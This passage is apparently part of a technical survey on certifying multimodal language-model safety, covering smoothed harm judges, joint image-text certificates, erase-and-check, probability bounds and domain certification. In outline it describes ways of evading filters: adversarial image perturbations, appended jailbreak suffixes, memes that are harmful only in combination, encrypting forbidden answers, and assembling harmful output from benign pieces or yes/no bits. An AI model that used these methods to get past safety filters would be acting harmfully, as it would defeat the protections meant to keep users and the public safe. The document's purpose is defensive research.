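Reading every possible case stops being feasible almost immediately with patch tokens. Choosing one of 16,000 codewords conveys log₂ 16,000 ≈ 13.97 bits, so Q-MLLM's 576 patch tokens can convey up to

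576 × 13.97 ≈ 8,044 bits,

or about one kilobyte. The table compares this with the filter and with two other discretized models.

| Token list | Tokens | Bits per token | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-MLLM, filter | 1 | 7 | 7 bits |
| Q-MLLM, patches | 576 | 14 | 1.0 kilobytes |
| Chameleon | 1,024 | 13 | 1.7 kilobytes |
| Apertus 1.5 | 1,024 | 17 | 2.2 kilobytes |

Running Q-MLLM on every combination of just two patch tokens, 256 million in all, would take almost ten years for a single typed prompt.

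A kilobyte is also ample room for an instruction. At the usual eight bits per character, it holds about 1,000 characters of English, and a forbidden request of 15 words takes up perhaps 90 of them. These totals are upper limits, since a model uses some codewords more than others and real images can't produce every combination. But reading tests confirm that patch tokens carry text. The models that Zou and colleagues trained for comparison scored 68.2 on DocVQA with a single codebook of 16,384 entries (14 bits per patch), against 81.9 with continuous features. On TextVQA, which asks about writing in photographs, the scores were 51.3 and 71.3.

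Sixteen codebooks, or 224 bits per patch, closed the gap, with scores of 84.0 and 71.9. At that rate, 576 patches would carry about 16 kilobytes. Developers who want a model to read documents therefore have a strong reason to enlarge its token lists, and larger lists make exhaustive inspection even less practical.

Inspecting the 16,000 codewords one at a time wouldn't solve the problem either. A codeword might represent a bit of sky or part of a printed letter, and neither is harmful by itself. Banning every codeword that could appear in a written threat would also stop the model from reading harmless text, such as a shopping list.

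## Can harmful output itself be certified?

Researchers can certify properties close to "the output is not harmful", but each certificate replaces harm with something a computer can measure: a judge model's label, a filter's classification of the request, or the probability of a particular answer. How much safety a certificate provides depends on how closely the measured property matches real harm.

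### A vote on the judge's label

Seferis and colleagues hold the typed request fixed, use a harm judge to label the model's answers, and take a smoothing vote over the labels. The share *p* of harmless answers determines the certified radius, as in ordinary smoothing.

They tested this on LLaVA 1.6, with Google's Gemma 2 as the judge. The 40 harmful requests, including one for instructions for robbing a bank, came from earlier research on image jailbreaks. With σ = 0.5 and 10,000 noisy copies, the average certified radius was similar to those of smoothed image classifiers. With these settings, even a unanimous vote certifies a radius of only 1.6, far below the 12.2 needed for an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. At least one request got no certificate because most of the model's answers to it were harmful.

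A rough certificate doesn't need many copies. Seferis and colleagues estimate that *n* copies give a fraction

1 − 1.64*z*/√*n*

of the radius that unlimited copies would give, where *z* is about 3.29 for a 0.1% chance of error. The formula predicts 46% for 100 copies and 95% for 10,000. In the experiments, 100 copies gave about half the radius of 10,000. They took 2.8 seconds on four A100 graphics processors, and 1,000 copies took 38 seconds. Llama 3.2, another model that reads images, followed the same pattern.

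If a codebook kept every token unchanged, the answer would also stay the same. A person could read that one answer, so this certificate would need neither a vote nor an automatic judge. If a few tokens can change, the answers can differ and the vote is necessary again.

### When the judge makes mistakes

Let *q* be the share of answers that the judge labels harmless, and suppose it mislabels a share *e* of both harmful and harmless answers. Then

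*q* = *p*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *p*)*e*, which gives *p* = (*q* − *e*)/(1 − 2*e*).

If the judge labels a share *q* = 90% of the answers harmless and has an error rate of *e* = 5%, the true share *p* is 94.4%. The correction raises the estimate because most answers are harmless, so the judge wrongly flags more harmless answers than it wrongly passes harmful ones. Seferis and colleagues conclude that one can use *q* in place of *p* without knowing *e*, as long as *e* is below ½.

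That conclusion depends on the two kinds of mistake being equally likely. Suppose instead that the judge passes a tenth of harmful answers and never flags a harmless one. If it labels 55% of the answers harmless, then

0.55 = *p* + 0.1(1 − *p*),

so *p* is exactly 0.5. The uncorrected formula would certify a radius of 0.06 at σ = 0.5, but the true radius is zero. Setting *e* to 0.1 in the correction makes matters worse, because it puts *p* at 56%.

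The same judge's errors reduce the radius only slightly when nearly all the answers get the same label. If it labels 99% of the answers harmless, the true share is 98.9%, and the radius falls from 1.16 to 1.14.

The correction *p* ≥ *q* − *e* doesn't require symmetry, where *e* is now the share of all answers that the judge gets wrong. Even if every mistake is a harmful answer labelled harmless, the judge inflates the harmless share by at most *e*. In the first example, half the answers are harmful and the judge labels a tenth of those harmless, so *e* is 5% and the bound gives the correct 50%.

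The error rate also has to hold for the specific request and image being judged. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) bounds a judge's average error on future prompts and responses from the same distribution as the certification sample. But a judge with an average error of 1% over 100 requests may always be wrong about one of them. An attacker who finds that request can keep using it, which changes the distribution, so the bound no longer applies.

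In their experiments, Seferis and colleagues show Gemma the model's answer but not the request or the image. An answer such as "Yes, you can safely mix those" may therefore look harmless whatever the question was. They do not report how often Gemma makes either kind of mistake.

### The vote is not the answer

The certificate applies to the label produced by the vote, but a user wants an answer. Seferis and colleagues acknowledge that the smoothed system and the original model produce different types of output. The vote can't certify the original model, because a model that gave a harmful answer only to the exact, noise-free image would still receive a unanimous "harmless" vote.

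A developer could return the answer from one randomly chosen noisy copy, but a harmless majority leaves room for harmful answers. If 99% of the answers are harmless at σ = 0.5, an attack of length 0.5 is well within the certified radius of 1.16. Yet the smoothing theorem guarantees only that at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.99) − 0.5/0.5) ≈ 90.8%

of the answers remain harmless. In the worst case, an attacker who tries ten times has a 62% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. Showing only answers that the judge has passed would lower the risk, but the safety of each answer would then depend on the judge, without a certificate.

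The certificate is more useful when the right response is a refusal. A developer can block the request if most of the answers are harmful and send a standard refusal otherwise. The guarantee then covers the choice between these two actions, and the user never sees a freely written answer. This works only if the developer already knows that the request calls for a refusal.

### Changing the image and the text together

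The person who sends the image usually also types the request, so separate certificates for the two aren't enough. Suppose a filter flags any request with a risk score above 5, and a particular request scores 10. If changing the image can lower the score by 3 and changing the text can lower it by another 3, neither change alone gets the request past the filter, but together they bring the score down to 4.

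Delattre and colleagues (May 2026) cover both changes in one proof. The attacker may change the image by up to ε in the ℓ2 norm and append up to *d* tokens to the text. The defender adds Gaussian noise to the image and randomly replaces some of the tokens in the part of the prompt the attacker can write to. The certificate guarantees that LLaVA-Guard, a model that classifies image-text pairs as safe or unsafe, will still flag a pair after any permitted attack.

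The proof finds the filter that would suffer most from the attack, given that it flags a share *p* of the clean pair's noisy copies. For each noisy copy, it compares the probability of that copy after the attack with its probability before. The worst filter flags the copies with the lowest ratios, because the attack makes these the rarest. Let γ₁(*z*) be the ratio for a noisy text *z*, and *r* the length of the image change. The worst filter flags every copy with a ratio up to some cutoff *t*. Writing

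*A*(*z*) = [*r*²/2 + σ²(log *t* − log γ₁(*z*))] / (σ*r*),

the cutoff is the value of *t* for which the average of Φ(*A*(*z*)) over the clean pair's noisy texts equals *p*. After the attack, the filter still flags at least the average of

Φ(*A*(*z*) − *r*/σ)

over the attacked pair's noisy texts. If the text doesn't change, γ₁ is always 1 and the result is the ordinary smoothing formula. Text noise alone produces only certain ratios, so the cutoff can fall on a tie. The continuous image noise breaks the ties, which is why a computer can find *t* by a simple search.

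The smoothed filter is far stricter than a majority vote. It flags a pair if it classifies more than 0.0046% of the noisy copies as unsafe, or about one in 22,000. With σ = 1 and half the copies flagged, this threshold gives an image radius of 3.91, while a majority vote would give zero, so the radii are not comparable with those of ordinary smoothed classifiers. The low threshold also causes false alarms, because when the defender uses 10,000 copies and a 99% confidence level, four unsafe verdicts are enough to flag a pair.

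The evaluation used 400 memes whose image and text LLaVA-Guard classifies as safe separately but unsafe together. The averages below come from the 100 memes for which at least one method could produce a certificate.

| Method | Average image radius (ℓ2) | Average number of appended tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Image noise only | 3.99 | 0 |
| Text noise only | 0 | 3.26 |
| Both | 3.76, with one appended token | 3.07 |

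The joint guarantee is nearly as strong as the separate ones, but it covers only very short additions. If the attacker can replace any token in the prompt, the average guarantee falls to 0.33 tokens, so most of these memes have no certificate even for a single replacement. Certifying one pair took about 500 seconds on an H100 processor, compared with 156 seconds for the image alone.

Longer additions are hard to certify because the noise has to replace every added token. In the main experiments, the noise replaced each token with a probability of 25%, so it replaces all of three appended tokens in 1.6% of the copies and all of five in 0.1%. The worst-case filter fails on nearly every copy in which at least one of the attacker's tokens remains. A certificate for five tokens therefore requires the filter to flag roughly 99.9% of the clean copies, and almost no memes met that condition. Always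 replacing every token in an eight-token suffix protects against anything the attacker writes there, but Delattre and colleagues could then certify only 41% of examples, down from 71%.

They also attacked the smoothed filter directly on 20 examples. At the certified budgets, the smoothed probability of a "safe" verdict was about 74% under attack, and four extra tokens raised it to 90%. Breaking the certificate would require a probability above 99.995%. The same attacks would have got these pairs past a filter that used a majority vote, so the protection depends heavily on the strict threshold.

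A codebook could make a joint certificate much simpler. Suppose a proof shows that no permitted image change alters any token, and the encoder doesn't read the typed text. The filter then receives the original image tokens whatever the attacker types, so a text certificate computed with those tokens also covers joint attacks. This may be token stability's most useful contribution to safety, but it requires every token to stay the same.

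*MMCert* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) certifies models with several kinds of input, using random samples of the input instead of noise. In one test, a model recognized emotions from 108 video frames and 79,380 audio frames. The defence repeatedly picked 5 video frames and 1,000 audio frames at random and took a vote among the model's answers. If an attacker changes eight frames of each kind, about 61% of the samples contain none of them. The certificate therefore holds if the winning emotion leads the next by at least 78 percentage points in the vote. *MMCert* guaranteed a correct answer for more than 40% of the recordings.

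Their budget is the number of changed elements, regardless of how much each one changes, so it suits an attack on a few frames or pixels but not faint noise across a whole picture. The method also fails if harm depends on details that the samples leave out. When Delattre and colleagues tried this kind of sampling on their memes, it certified none of them.

Sampling could also work on image tokens if a joint Lipschitz bound limited how many of them an attacker could change. If a model voted between two labels, seeing a random 58 of the 576 tokens each time, and the vote was unanimous, the winning label could stay the same with up to six tokens changed. Allowing six changes is less demanding than requiring all 576 tokens to stay the same, but the model would have to recognize harm from a tenth of the picture.

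### Erasing what the attacker added

Many text jailbreaks add a string of tokens to a harmful request. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) gives a simple proof of safety against such additions. Its erase-and-check procedure runs a safety filter on the whole prompt and on every version with 1 to *d* tokens removed from the end, and rejects the prompt if the filter flags any of them. If an attacker has appended at most *d* tokens, one of those versions is the original request. The procedure therefore rejects the prompt whenever the filter flags the original request on its own.

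Certifying the procedure only requires running the filter on ordinary harmful requests, without attacks or noise, because the filter's detection rate on these requests is a lower bound on the procedure's detection rate under attack. Kumar and colleagues got 92% on 520 requests with Llama 2 as the filter, and 100% on 120 requests with DistilBERT, a much smaller model they trained for the task.

Checking shortened versions of each prompt takes more computation and creates more chances for a false alarm. With up to 20 tokens erased from the end, the Llama 2 version accepted 97% of safe prompts and the DistilBERT version 98%. If the attacker can scatter tokens throughout the prompt, the procedure has to try every combination of deletions. With DistilBERT, that took 0.32 seconds for up to two tokens, 4.59 seconds for four and 28.11 seconds for six.

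The guarantee doesn't cover rewording. If an attacker paraphrases a request so that the filter no longer recognizes it, erasing tokens won't bring back the original wording. The 8% of requests that Llama 2 missed also have no protection.

*Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) offers a probabilistic guarantee for SmoothLLM, a related defence that randomly alters characters in several copies of a prompt and takes a vote among the responses. The guarantee relies on a curve fitted to the success rates of known attacks. A new kind of attack may not follow that curve, so the guarantee is weaker than a certificate that holds for every permitted input.

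Erase-and-check also suggests a strong defence against a perturbed image beside a harmful request. A developer can erase the whole image and run the filter on the typed text alone. If the filter flags the text, the system rejects the request, however the attacker changes the image. This takes one extra check and needs neither a codebook nor a limit on the perturbation. It would also reject some innocent requests, such as "How do I kill this?" beside a photograph of a weed. It can't catch the memes that Delattre and colleagues studied, whose text is safe alone, or a forbidden request written inside the picture.

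Erasing individual image tokens is less promising. An image attack replaces tokens instead of adding them, so erasing the altered ones leaves gaps in the image, and the filter would have to recognize the harmful content from what remains. Allowing for just two altered tokens out of 576 means checking about 166,000 versions of the image, which would take more than two days at Q-MLLM's speed of 1.18 seconds per query.

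### Bounding the probability of an answer

A filter can miss a harmful request, so a developer may also want an upper limit on the probability of a harmful answer. Sampling can give one for a single prompt. If 1,000 sampled answers are all harmless, the model's probability of giving a harmful one is below 0.46% with 99% confidence. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) adds a way to find a lower limit. Harmful answers are so rare that ordinary sampling usually gives a lower limit of zero, so the method steers generation towards them while keeping the calculation valid.

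*BEAVER* (2025) computes bounds without random sampling. It adds up the probabilities of possible answers and tracks the probability it hasn't yet assigned. The method only works for properties that a program can check reliably, and each result still applies to only one prompt.

*Lumos* (2025) bounds the probability of a safe answer when a request is randomly combined with jailbreak texts. It tested ten requests with 50 randomly chosen jailbreaks each. For three of them, the lower bound was zero for both Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 4B. Qwen's upper bound on those three was 21%, which shows that the model was unsafe. An attacker doesn't choose jailbreaks at random, so even a good result on this test wouldn't bound the damage from the most effective one.

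Covering every prompt is much harder. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) formalizes this difference for prompts that cause a model to leak information. Anyone can efficiently check a proposed leaking prompt by running the model on it. Certifying that no such prompt exists requires accounting for a number of prompts that grows exponentially with prompt length.

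Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025) avoid searching through prompts in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*. They want to keep a specialized chatbot on its topic, so they train a small guide model only on text about that topic. The main model proposes an answer *y* to a prompt *x*. The system returns it only if

*L*(*y*|*x*) ≤ 2^(*kN*) *G*(*y*),

where *L* is the main model's probability for the answer, *G* is the guide's, *N* is the number of tokens in the answer and *k* sets the strictness. After *T* rejected proposals, the system declines to answer.

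The guide never reads the prompt, so an attacker can't use the prompt to change *G*(*y*). Each attempt produces *y* with probability *L*(*y*|*x*), and the system accepts it only if that probability is below the limit. The total probability of returning *y* is therefore at most

*T* · 2^(*kN*) · *G*(*y*) for every possible prompt.

With *T* = 1 and *k* = 5, if the guide gives a 20-token off-topic answer an average probability of 1/128 per token, the bound is 2⁻⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion. If it gives an on-topic answer an average of 1/8 per token, the bound is above 1 and has no effect.

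The same proof would work for a multimodal model, since the bound doesn't depend on the image either. The guarantee would cover every image without requiring a perturbation budget, an encoder bound or a codebook. Rounding the image features would not strengthen it.

Its weakness is that it bounds the probability of each answer separately. A harmful explanation may have ten places where any of 16 wordings would do, which makes 2⁴⁰ versions. If each version has a bound of 2⁻⁴⁰, the bounds add up to 1, which puts no limit on the chance that the model gives one of them. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that they can't add up the bounds for all forbidden answers, so they report the largest bound on a finite test set.

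Emde and colleagues suggest a bound of about 10⁻⁹ for a service that handles ten requests a second and can tolerate one forbidden answer a year. That bound allows any particular forbidden answer to appear about once every three years, so with a list of 1,000 forbidden answers it allows almost one a day.

They tested a medical chatbot based on Llama 3 8B, using answers to non-medical questions as the forbidden set. The table shows the score on PubMedQA, a set of medical questions. An answer counted toward the score only if the main model chose correctly and the system accepted the correct explanation.

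| Largest bound on any test answer | PubMedQA score |
|---|---|
| No certificate | 73.4% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 66.7% |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 47.7% |

An answer can also be harmful while staying on topic. The guide is too small to reliably distinguish similar sentences with opposite meanings, so it might accept both a correct dose and a dangerous one. It also doesn't use the prompt, so it can't detect whether an answer fits the question. In Emde and colleagues' example, a tax chatbot could answer "Once a year" when asked how often to shower. They describe the method as a way of "shushing" a model and doubt that it can align one.

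### Harm spread over several answers

All these methods assess one request or one answer at a time. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue in *LLM Censorship* that harm can't always be identified that way. A user could ask in separate conversations for an email that invites people to download a file, a function that records keystrokes and a function that sends a file to a server. Each has legitimate uses, but together they can be used to steal passwords. A judge could label all three answers correctly and still not prevent the harm.

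A user can also get a forbidden answer past a filter by asking the model to encrypt it, then decrypting it themselves. Glukhov and colleagues prove that if a model can apply any reversible code, and the filter has no information about which codes the user can undo, then any text might be an encoded forbidden answer. To block every such answer, a filter would have to block all text. The paper also uses Rice's theorem to show that no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour is acceptable.

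These results are weaker in practice than they sound. Rice's theorem concerns idealized computers with unlimited memory, as Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge. The result about codes applies to filters that check only the output. A filter that also checks the request may detect the instruction to encrypt. Domain certification would also block many encrypted answers, because a guide trained on medical text assigns a very low probability to a string of random letters.

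Combining harmless pieces is harder to prevent, but the attacker has to know which pieces to request and how they fit together. If the pieces are as small as single letters, the attacker must already know the answer and learns nothing from the model. The risk is greatest when each piece takes expertise to produce but the pieces are easy to assemble.

Restricting the model to a short list of approved answers doesn't completely solve the problem. Even if the model can answer only "yes" or "no", a user can ask for a forbidden text one binary digit at a time. At eight digits per character, 1,000 characters take 8,000 questions. A filter that checks each answer separately can't detect this, but a company that monitors its users could. Glukhov and colleagues therefore recommend treating misuse as a security problem, with access controls and user monitoring alongside filters.

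A codebook doesn't help against any of these strategies, because the attacker never has to alter an image. With a finite list of outputs, though, a developer could in principle check combinations in advance. A robot with ten commands has 100,000 possible sequences of five commands, which a developer could test in a simulator, but it has 10²⁰ sequences of twenty, which is too many to test.
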